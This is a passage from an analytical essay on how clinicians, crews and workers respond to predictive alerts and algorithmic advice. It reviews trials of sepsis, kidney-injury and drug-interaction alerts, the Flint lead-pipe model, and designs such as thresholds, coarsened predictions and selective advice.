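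How much time an alert can save also depends on how fast staff already are. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two randomized trials in which alerts sped up treatment. One, at a Thai hospital, compared 256 sepsis patients whose staff got alerts from a machine-learning model with 318 whose staff did not. The model had an AUC of 0.93, and the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. But the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, because staff were already quick. The other trial covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis in a department where antibiotics took a median of 3.0 hours. A warning in the patient's record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut this to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with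 22.5 for the other patients.

Software can avoid some useless alerts by waiting to see whether staff act. Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care* describes a randomized trial in which doctors got a reminder only if part of the recommended sepsis treatment still hadn't been ordered within an hour of the deadline. Among the 1,377 patients who met this condition, the reminder raised the odds of doctors ordering everything on time by 56%, though more complete orders don't always save lives.

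### Prompt and slow responses to the same alert

The most widely cited evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system whose alerts clinicians confirm or dismiss. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 clinicians at five Johns Hopkins sites used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The main analysis of deaths covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics when the alert came. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest.

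All these patients had an alert, so the comparison measures the effect of confirming an alert promptly, not the effect of having alerts. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm promptly. Suppose that half of the patients have typical sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have confusing symptoms, several other illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the typical cases and 30% of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect, 13% of the promptly confirmed patients will die, compared with 17% of the others.

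The bias can also go the other way, because clinicians may respond fastest to patients who are obviously close to death. The researchers adjusted for recorded signs of illness, but records may not show how puzzling a case looked or how busy the ward was. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded a company that develops TREWS. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, which is still needed to test whether faster responses improve outcomes.

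In *Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process Innovation*, Adjerid, Ayvaci and Özer (2023) studied a large US hospital system that introduced sepsis alerts one unit at a time. They applied the alert's rule to patients' vital signs to find earlier visits in which an alert would have sounded, much as Harris and Yellen did for trucks. This let them avoid comparing prompt with slow responders. They estimate that the program cut the risk of dying from sepsis by 45%, which implies a fall from about 11% to 6%, and prevented 181 deaths among 3,739 sepsis patients.

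The 45% is the effect of the whole program, which combined the alert software with direct channels for coordinating care and a standard process for diagnosing and treating sepsis. It would be a very large effect for an alert alone, which might have achieved much less. The order in which units joined may not have been random. The benefit was smaller when a unit was busier than usual or had received more inaccurate alerts, and it shrank over time.

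Deaths may also fall for unrelated reasons while a hospital introduces alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients at English hospital groups from 2010 to 2020. After sepsis screening began, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower in every group. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening.

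### The largest randomized trial of sepsis alerts

SCREEN, a trial by Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested an alert that used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The alert sounded when a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The software first ran silently on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. About every two months, the researchers switched on the alerts in another five wards, in random order, until all had them. This kind of staged rollout is called a stepped-wedge trial. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the analysis covers 60,055 patients.

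As *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* explains, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarizes trials, gives figures for what happened to the patients who set off an alert:

| Share of patients with an alert | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
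|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73% | 12% |
| Lactate blood test within 12 hours | 14% | 10% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14% | 7% |
| Blood cultures during the stay | 60% | 50% |
| New antibiotics during the stay | 81% | 72% |

Some patients in the hidden group also had acknowledged alerts, probably because they moved between wards or their ward switched over during their stay.

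After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), although the raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. The raw comparison is misleading because most patients with alerts in a stepped-wedge trial come from the later months. Those months had more patients with COVID-19 (11.8% of patients with alerts, compared with 5.2% of those without) and more with weakened immune systems. The adjusted figure compares wards during the same period, but it is reliable only if the researchers modeled those changes correctly.

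Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the journal article for stressing the relative reduction without discussing whether the absolute one matters to patients. The adjusted estimate implies one fewer death for every 206 patients screened, which would be an excellent result for simple software, but it is doubtful that the alerts prevented that many deaths. That rate implies about 143 fewer deaths among 29,442 patients. By the unadjusted figures in the table, only about 330 more patients got early fluids and about 370 more got antibiotics. To prevent 143 deaths, treatment would have had to save roughly four in ten of the extra patients who got antibiotics.

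The alerts may also have sped up treatment that patients would have received later anyway, and the changing mix of patients may hide part of the alerts' effect on care. Even so, the true reduction is probably well below 15%. Fewer patients also needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, but there were relative increases of 24% in emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, 20% in new kidney dialysis and 30% in *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause. If the alerts worked by getting patients treated before they collapsed, arrests should have become rarer.

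A smaller effect would be easier to reconcile with other trials. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues, who used two machine-learning models to warn of septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Staff gave early treatment to 39.0% of patients when the alerts were visible and 38.9% when they were not. Time to antibiotics and the frequency of shock hardly changed either. Since the alerts did not change what staff did, this trial can't show whether earlier treatment would have helped.

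### Alerts that pass from nurses to doctors

In many hospitals, the person who sees an alert first can't order the treatment. A nurse may check the patient and take blood, but a doctor usually has to prescribe the antibiotics. In SCREEN, nurses and physicians each acknowledged alerts for over 70% of the patients concerned, yet only 14% of patients got a lactate test within 12 hours. Acknowledging an alert takes much less time than examining the patient, reaching the doctor and agreeing on a diagnosis.

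Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025), in *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, study this hand-off in a collaboration with University Hospitals in Cleveland, asking how a nurse's response to a sepsis alert affects whether the physician follows the prescribed process. Comparing prompt nurses with slow ones makes this effect hard to isolate, because if a patient looks very ill, the nurse and physician will both respond quickly, even if neither influences the other. An instrumental-variable analysis could use the number of other patients assigned to the nurse, but on a crowded ward that number often rises with the physician's workload.

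A trial can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the alert. Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes one such trial, SEPTIC, which assigns 25,668 emergency patients to four groups, with the alert going to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. A second part, in Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for inpatients*, covers 12,284 patients on hospital wards. Suppose alerting only the nurse raised timely treatment by 4 percentage points, alerting only the clinician raised it by 6, and alerting both raised it by 14. The 4 points beyond the sum of the two separate effects would come from both having the same information at once. SEPTIC also excludes patients already being treated, so the results won't include alerts that come too late to matter.

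Nurses sometimes recognize danger before an alert system detects it. When they are worried about a patient, they look in more often and record more observations, sometimes before the vital signs change. CONCERN, an early warning system from Columbia University and its partners, is based on this pattern. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it uses the frequency and timing of these checks to calculate an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. The nurse may already know the patient is at risk, but the score may still alert a doctor who hasn't seen the patient since the morning.

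The researchers tested CONCERN for a year in a trial that randomized hospital units. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them in units using CONCERN. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which suggests that doctors acted on the scores.

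This is stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because the trial assigned units to the system at random. But the fall in deaths is more than twice the adjusted figure in SCREEN, and a second trial might well find a smaller one. Staff knew which units had CONCERN, so they may have changed their care in other ways. The trial counted deaths in hospital, so if doctors sent some dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, recorded deaths would fall even if nobody lived longer. Nurses might also start to record more observations to raise a patient's score. That could make the score more useful at first, but less useful if everyone did it for every patient.

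### Free staff and free beds

Doctors can transfer more patients to intensive care only if there are beds. Peter Liu, commenting on CONCERN in the newsletter JournalFeed, hopes to use a similar system but thinks hospitals should first expand intensive care. Without extra beds, an alert about one patient may delay the transfer of another, and a trial that counts only patients with alerts would miss that harm.

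Staff time is limited in the same way. Suppose that a hospital has one rapid-response team, a group of specialists who come when a patient suddenly gets worse. Calls arrive at random, and each keeps the team busy for s minutes on average, though some take much longer than others. If the team is busy for a share u of the day, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = s × u / (1 − u).

With 24 calls a day of 30 minutes each, the team is busy half the time and the average wait is 30 minutes. If a new alert adds 12 calls a day, the team is busy three quarters of the time and the average wait rises to 90 minutes. The alert would then have to give more than an hour's extra warning to make up for the longer queue. A team that sees the sickest patients first can protect them from most of this delay, but less urgent patients wait even longer. Adjerid and colleagues found that sepsis alerts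 helped less on busy days, as one would expect, and congested workshops can delay truck repairs in the same way.

In some hospitals, the alert now calls the rapid response team directly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation of one such system by Nahass and colleagues. The team was called more often and fewer patients died. Because the alert itself makes calls, the increase doesn't show that nurses or doctors recognized danger sooner. The automatic calls also explain why calls rose here while escalations fell in the Stanford threshold study, where the alert brought a nurse and a physician together. The lower mortality is an association, and other changes in care or in the mix of patients could have contributed to it.

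Researchers can't easily attribute better outcomes to an alert if they haven't measured how staff responded. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed Korean hospitals that began using a cardiac arrest predictor at different times. Outcomes improved, especially for patients with sepsis. Staff stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner after an alert, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not record whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, and they rightly present faster treatment as only a possible explanation for the better outcomes.

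### Kidney alerts without a good treatment

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects up to 18% of patients on general hospital wards. Doctors diagnose it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An alert triggered by that rise is therefore accurate almost by definition. But creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail, and no drug reliably repairs them. Doctors can stop medicines that harm the kidneys, correct the patient's fluids, look for the cause and, in severe cases, start dialysis.

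In 2015, Wilson and colleagues published the first randomized trial of these alerts, run at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that they assigned 1,201 patients to have an alert and 1,192 to usual care. After seven days, the groups did not differ in a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Doctors also called in kidney specialists and prescribed drugs that can harm the kidneys about as often in both groups.

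In a larger trial by Wilson's group, published in the *BMJ* in 2021, alerts did change some of the care. The trial randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or suffered further kidney damage. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

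This difference could be due to chance, but even if the researchers had looked at ten independent subgroups, a difference this large would have turned up by luck in at least one of them only about 3% of the time (p = 0.003). Non-teaching hospitals often have fewer doctors on the ward at night and fewer kidney specialists to ask. A doctor who gets an alert there may give fluids to a patient whose heart can't cope with them, or stop a drug that the patient needs. However, the measured changes in care did not seem to account for the extra deaths, so the cause remains unknown. A hospital without specialists should probably not switch on such alerts without checking whether its own patients do better. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes another warning sign from the 2015 trial, in which surgical patients with an alert had dialysis more often.

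*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often, recorded the diagnosis more often, used more dialysis and gave patients fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Kidney injuries were less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die. A stepped-wedge trial that *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* cites had similar results. Staff recognized more kidney injuries and did more about them, and patients went home sooner, but deaths within 30 days did not fall. In the break-even rule, this corresponds to an effectiveness e close to zero, at least for preventing deaths, which a more precise alert can't make up for.

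Studies without random assignment have been more favorable. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten, seven of which found better outcomes for patients. One possible reason is that alerts lead hospitals to record mild cases they used to overlook. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 kidney injuries a year, and 20 of those patients died. With alerts, it also records 50 mild cases, and 2 of those patients die. Mortality among recorded cases falls from 20% to about 15%, even though no one lives longer. A randomized trial avoids this mistake by applying the same creatinine rule to identify cases in both groups.

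Alerts may still help some patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of the 2015 trial, which suggested that those most likely to benefit were older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine, whose kidney injury tends to develop slowly. This is plausible because a slow decline leaves more time to remove the cause. But researchers looking for the patients who did best will find some even if the alert does nothing, so the idea needs to be tested in a new trial.

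### Lead pipes in Flint

In hospitals, a nurse or doctor can usually decide whether to act on an alert, but in Flint, Michigan, officials made that decision for the work crews. After lead got into the city's drinking water, the state and federal governments set aside more than $125 million to replace service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the water system. The city's records were unreliable, and crews had to dig to be sure what a buried pipe was made of. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki et al., 2018) describes a model that estimated which homes had hazardous pipes and updated its estimates as crews reported what they found. The researchers used the model to recommend homes to the officials.

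At first, the city largely followed the recommendations. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in January 2019 that crews had dug at 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70%. The city then hired a new contractor, which stopped using the predictions and had crews dig at house after house in the areas it selected. By mid-December 2018, they had dug at 10,531 homes and found lead pipes at 1,567, or 15%.

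Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the crews had already dug at many of the homes most likely to have lead pipes. So the comparison can't show how many lead pipes the model would have found in 2018. Digging on a whole street also had advantages that the share of lead pipes doesn't measure. A family whose pipe turns out to be copper no longer has to worry about it, and officials don't have to explain why the crew skipped one house and dug up the lawn next door. But money spent on copper pipes was not available for lead ones, and families with lead pipes had to wait longer.

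Replacing lead pipes worked equally well in both years, and the crews were able to do it. The difference was the list of addresses they received. Training the crews to trust the model would have made no difference, and a study of how individual workers respond to predictions would have had nothing to measure.

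## Alert designs that change the response

An organization can change how staff respond to alerts without improving the predictor. It can send fewer alerts so that people notice the important ones, change how an alert describes the risk, let staff help shape the predictions, or make alerts harder to override. Each design affects a different step between prediction and outcome.

A design that raises the response rate can still make decisions worse. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or concerned problems that someone was already dealing with. If a new design had persuaded physicians to act on every alert, they would have taken ten needless actions for each useful one.

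### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to send fewer alerts is to raise the threshold, which also loses some true ones. Take again the predictor that monitors 10,000 machines, 100 of which will fail. If its scores follow the same two bell curves as before, halving the number of alerts has these effects:

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 575 | 287 |
| True alerts | 80 | 68 |
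| False alerts | 495 | 219 |
| Precision | 14% | 24% |

Halving the number of alerts loses 12 of the 80 true alerts, or 15%. The loss is larger with a weaker predictor. By the same calculation, halving the number of high-severity truck alerts would miss about 35% of the breakdowns that the full set caught.

The 288 alerts that disappear have a precision of only 4%. If the break-even risk is 10%, mechanics are better off without them, even if they respond to the remaining alerts as before. If it is 3%, those alerts were worth acting on, and the change helps only if mechanics respond more often to the rest. Suppose they act on 40% of alerts and can't tell which are true, so they reach 32 of the 80 failures. With half the alerts, they have to act on 47% to reach as many. If they already acted on 90%, they reached 72 failures, and no response rate could match that because only 68 failures now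 set off an alert.

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore raised a threshold of this kind in January 2014. It stopped showing warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. For orders with a single alert, the researchers could tell which kind of warning the user had accepted:

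| Interaction alerts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The acceptance rate almost doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. As at the children's hospital that removed irrelevant alerts, the rate could have risen without staff becoming more attentive, for example if they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones. Their response to other warnings suggests that the lighter load made little difference. They accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate drugs before and after the change, and their acceptance rate for allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

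Knight and colleagues did not judge whether the accepted warnings were useful, and they couldn't see whether someone who erased an order placed it again later, so it is unclear whether patients were worse off.

### Suppressing alerts that people rightly ignore

An organization can also look for particular alerts that people have good reason to ignore, since one rule sometimes causes much of the problem. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88% of the alerts. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused half of them. Some false alerts arose because the software checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period. If the blood-thinner alerts mostly appear when a patient switches from one drug to the other, a shorter period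 would remove those alerts and keep the ones about patients who get both drugs at once.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested how patients' medication changes when doctors see only the relevant drug interaction alerts. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) set out the plan for this stepped-wedge trial in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that, with the tailored alerts, the units gave patients 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

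This is better evidence than an acceptance rate, because removing alerts that doctors ignore can't by itself change which drugs patients receive. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the trial tested the effect of introducing alerts, so the overall result can't show how much of the benefit came from reducing alerts.

The same review reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. At those rates, staff would accept about 10 of every 100 alerts, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. Even if all 10 accepted alerts were useful, the ideal response rate would be only about 24%.

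Software can help find alerts worth removing. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that used machine learning to find situations in which staff were unlikely to accept an alert. One example was a reminder to screen a hospice patient for breast cancer. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made to the alerts by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts. The project did not test whether staff would then respond better to the remaining alerts. The other 94% of suggestions had no such support, so applying all of them automatically could have removed useful alerts.

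A filter can also screen each alert without human review. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained several models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The best model, a neural network, predicted whether the physician would accept the alert with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers suggest hiding alerts that the physician would probably reject, or showing them less intrusively, and emailing each physician a weekly report of all alerts.

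This filter's weakness is that it predicts what physicians do rather than what is good for patients. Its inputs include the physician's identity, so a physician who wrongly ignores a warning would see it less often. A weekly email may come too late to correct the prescription. Based on the published error rates, the filter would hide about 42% of alerts and raise the acceptance rate from about 58% to 88%, even if no physician changed a decision.

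Hospitals have little experience with such filters. The review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* found only two studies in which a hospital had put the method into practice, and none that had validated a model externally.

Another risk of hiding alerts from people who seem not to need them is that experts also make mistakes when they are distracted or forget something. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning against turning alerts off for experts for this reason. An experienced physician may know about a drug interaction and still overlook it on a busy night.

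### Severity tiers and coarser predictions

An organization can show which alerts matter most instead of removing some. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one center displayed alerts differently depending on their severity. Across 71,350 alerts, providers complied with 29% at that center and 10% at the other.

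Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. The hospital with tiers blocked those orders completely, so the 100% shows only that the block worked. Compliance with moderately severe alerts was 29% with tiers and 10% without, which is better evidence that tiers affect people's judgment. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and higher compliance doesn't show that decisions were better.

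An alert can instead show the estimated probability, which is more detailed. Someone who uses information perfectly can't do worse with an exact probability than with a simple "high" or "low", but someone who uses it imperfectly can. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) explain why in *Calibrated Coarsening*. Coarsening means grouping predictions into a few categories, such as above and below 50%.

Suppose a loan officer should approve an application if the applicant is more likely than not to repay. The AI's estimate already includes everything useful in the application, but the officer averages it with a first impression. The officer knows that applicants above 50% have an average probability of 75%:

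| What the officer sees | First impression: 35% | First impression: 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI estimate of 60% | 47.5%, reject | 40%, reject |
| AI estimate of 90% | 62.5%, approve | 55%, approve |
| "Above 50%" | 55%, approve | 47.5%, reject |

All these applicants should get the loan. With exact estimates, the officer with the 35% impression wrongly rejects the applicant at 60%. A coarser message groups that applicant with stronger applicants, so that officer approves them all. But the officer with the 20% impression now rejects even the applicant at 90%. Coarser messages therefore help only if they correct more decisions than they make wrong.

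If the designer knew each officer's impression, the best message would have two categories and would do better than the exact estimate. Designers usually don't know these impressions. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cutoff between the categories is then approximately the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would change the decision. For a risk alert, that point is the break-even risk. The approximation gets worse if many people are close to changing their minds at that point, or if the people who follow the message differ a lot from the rest.

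In a test of this theory, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors judged simplified versions of real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. They saw no AI estimate, an exact probability, or only whether the probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Under the theory, 50% was the best threshold. Participants with that threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with exact probabilities and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with exact probabilities. Participants did less well with the other two thresholds, so the benefit didn't come from simplicity alone.

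The experiment suited coarsening because the participants' own judgment added nothing to the AI's estimate, so they would have done best by following the AI every time. The 50% threshold closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions, leaving participants about 6 points short. A technician who has heard an engine knock has information to add, and may need to know whether the estimated risk is 11% or 60% to weigh the two together.

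Every mistake also carried the same penalty for participants, so one threshold suited all decisions. A technician's break-even risk may be 10% in a quiet week and 25% when the workshop is full. In the busy week, an alert set at 10% doesn't show whether the risk is above 25%. Several risk bands would be a reasonable compromise, but the experiment did not test them.

People may also need different thresholds. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from participants' past decisions that about 45% of them would do better with a threshold other than 50%. Using the same decisions, they predicted with a statistical model that personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points.

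### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also withhold advice when the person would probably do better without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes such a system for predicting whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. The person makes an estimate first. The system then shows the algorithm's estimate only if a second model, given both estimates and the details of the case, predicts that the algorithm's is more accurate. The researchers trained this second model on 6,250 predictions that people had made in an earlier experiment.

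They tested it with 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, averaged over predictions, so 1 is perfect:

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Share who adopted it exactly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| At random | 68% | 0.755 |
| Always | 31% | 0.770 |
| When the second model judged it useful | 74% | 0.781 |
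| Only when it really was more accurate | 72% | 0.825 |

Participants adopted advice much more often when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Among those who got advice at random times, the ones who happened to get less of it adopted it more. Participants adopted randomly timed advice more than twice as often as constant advice but made worse predictions with it, so choosing the right moments to give advice mattered more than getting people to comply.

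The second model chose correctly 74% of the time. Participants who used it still scored slightly below the algorithm alone, which reached about 0.80, but they did better on a measure that penalizes large errors less. People without advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did. People who received selective advice still predicted zero 11.0% of the time.

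Selective advice led to fewer errors overall but more misses. If any estimate above 30% counts as a prediction of misconduct, participants given selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. They wrongly flagged 23% of the others, compared with 38%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice meant about 100 fewer false alarms and 31 more misses. That is an improvement if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A break-even risk of 30% implies that a miss is 2.3 times as bad, so selective advice was better by that standard, but it would be worse for an agency that considered a miss more than about three times as bad.

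When participants in the experiment saw no advice, their first estimate became final, so they couldn't take the silence as reassurance and change it. People at work could, and the hospital clinicians who withheld needed treatments when an AI deferred to them may have done so. The experiment's participants were also laypeople, and judges might respond differently.

### Using workers' forecasts and rules

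People may follow a system more willingly if they helped to shape it. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) tested this at a company that runs drink vending machines around Tokyo. Each week until the end of the season, an algorithm recommended which products to stock in each machine, then updated its estimates from the sales. In simulations, the algorithm raised revenue.

In the field, it didn't, because workers mostly ignored its advice. They had an incentive to increase sales, but they said they ignored the advice mainly because following it meant extra work, according to HKUST (2022), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. High-performing workers ignored it more than others. Kawaguchi then asked workers to forecast the sales of new products and used their forecasts as the algorithm's starting values. Workers became more willing to follow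 the recommendations, especially the high performers. HKUST (2023) describes the overall improvement as slight.

A bad forecast does limited damage in such a system because sales data gradually replace it. Suppose a worker expects a new iced tea to sell 40 bottles a week, but it sells 20. If the forecast counts as much as two weeks of data, the estimate after six weeks is

(2 × 40 + 6 × 20) / 8 = 25 bottles.

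Greater trust is only one possible reason for the higher compliance. Once the algorithm uses a worker's forecast, its recommendations move closer to what that worker would have done anyway, so compliance can rise even if nobody changes a decision. The forecasts may also contain information the algorithm lacks, which would improve its advice, particularly when the forecasts come from the best workers. Comparing compliance on recommendations that the forecasts changed with compliance on those they didn't would help separate these explanations.

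Using people's forecasts also doesn't reduce the extra work of changing products. Workers who followed the advice avoided doing so at busy machines and concentrated on machines with volatile sales. A manager who wants the products changed may have to give workers time to do it.

In machine maintenance, engineers have contributed rules instead of forecasts. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2022) describes a system that predicts problems with office computers and servers. Each day, it sends engineers a list of machines ranked by risk, and they can choose how many to see. When an engineer finds a prediction wrong, the system asks for a rule, such as that a computer with a certain number of memory warnings needs attention immediately. The final score is a weighted average of the original model's prediction and the engineers' rules. A rule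 counts more for machines that resemble the one that prompted it.

On data from 1,075 computers, adding 20 rules from engineers raised the share of problems the system caught (the true positive rate) from 69% to 77% and lowered the share of its alerts that were correct (precision) from 87% to 84%. But a "problem" meant an unusually large number of logged errors and warnings, and the engineers' rules also relied on warnings, so the improvement may be smaller for failures that users notice.

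The researchers also had engineers and customers check predictions on nine days. Most of the predictions led to a maintenance ticket, and many matched problems that users had noticed. Nikitin and Kaski project that the system could eventually halve user requests, because it produced more than three tickets a day at a company that received about six requests a day. This projection assumes that nearly every ticket prevents a request. The study shows that engineers' knowledge can improve predictions, but it doesn't show that engineers respond more when they contribute that knowledge, because it didn't compare engineers who could add rules with engineers who couldn't.

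### Work orders, hard stops and delegation

In the workstation system, a prediction became a ticket only if an engineer could identify a problem. A company could instead have each alert open a work order, which a technician must close if no work is needed. Nobody could then overlook an alert, but the repairs would still take technicians' time. If every high-severity truck alert led to a repair, the fleet of 693 trucks would have about 11 more repairs a week, an increase of about 16%. Some of these would displace more urgent jobs.

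An automatic order for an inspection would be easier to justify. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and identifies 80% of the trucks that are about to break down, without any false positives. Each of those then gets a $650 repair that prevents a $5,000 breakdown. Ordering an inspection pays if

risk × 0.8 × ($5,000 − $650) > $100,

which is true for any risk above about 3%. A $750 repair for every alerted truck pays only above 15%. The advantage depends on having a quick inspection that reveals the fault, which some engine problems don't allow.

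Organizations can also make alerts harder to override by requiring a reason or a password. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a system at Hokkaido University Hospital that required a password. Requiring a reason can help an organization find faulty alerts. If half of the overrides mention a switch between two drugs, the rule about those drugs probably needs correcting. But people in a hurry may pick the first reason on the list, so someone has to check a sample of the reasons against the actual cases.

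The strongest type of alert is a hard stop, which blocks the action. Penn Medicine describes a randomized trial of a "nearly hard stop" for clinicians who were about to combine the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it.

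None of the four patients whose treatment was delayed came to harm. The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, so the design changed about 85 more orders than ordinary practice would have, or roughly 20 for each delayed treatment. That could justify the delays if the drug combination often causes serious bleeding, but not if doctors could have managed it safely with blood tests. The response rate more than quadrupled, but that doesn't show which is true.

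A second person can review overrides without blocking orders, but this works only if the review happens before the drug does harm. At the teaching hospital where blood thinners caused half of the alerts, pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. That is between two and three changes for every 100 overrides reviewed, whereas a hard stop would have blocked all 100 orders.

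Finally, an organization can let the AI decide some cases. *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* (Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI together outperformed either alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to hand over. People chose poorly because they misjudged what the AI could do. The paper's own survey was about systems that predict machine failures. Respondents cared most about performance, followed by the effort a system requires and its transparency. These are stated preferences, which may not predict whether a technician accepts an automatic repair order.

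For truck repairs, a company could let the software order repairs itself when the risk exceeds 40% and leave other decisions to technicians, who know whether a part is in stock and how many trucks are waiting. Above that threshold, a repair is worthwhile in more than 99% of truck-weeks if repair costs follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Harris and Yellen estimated for the period with the tool.
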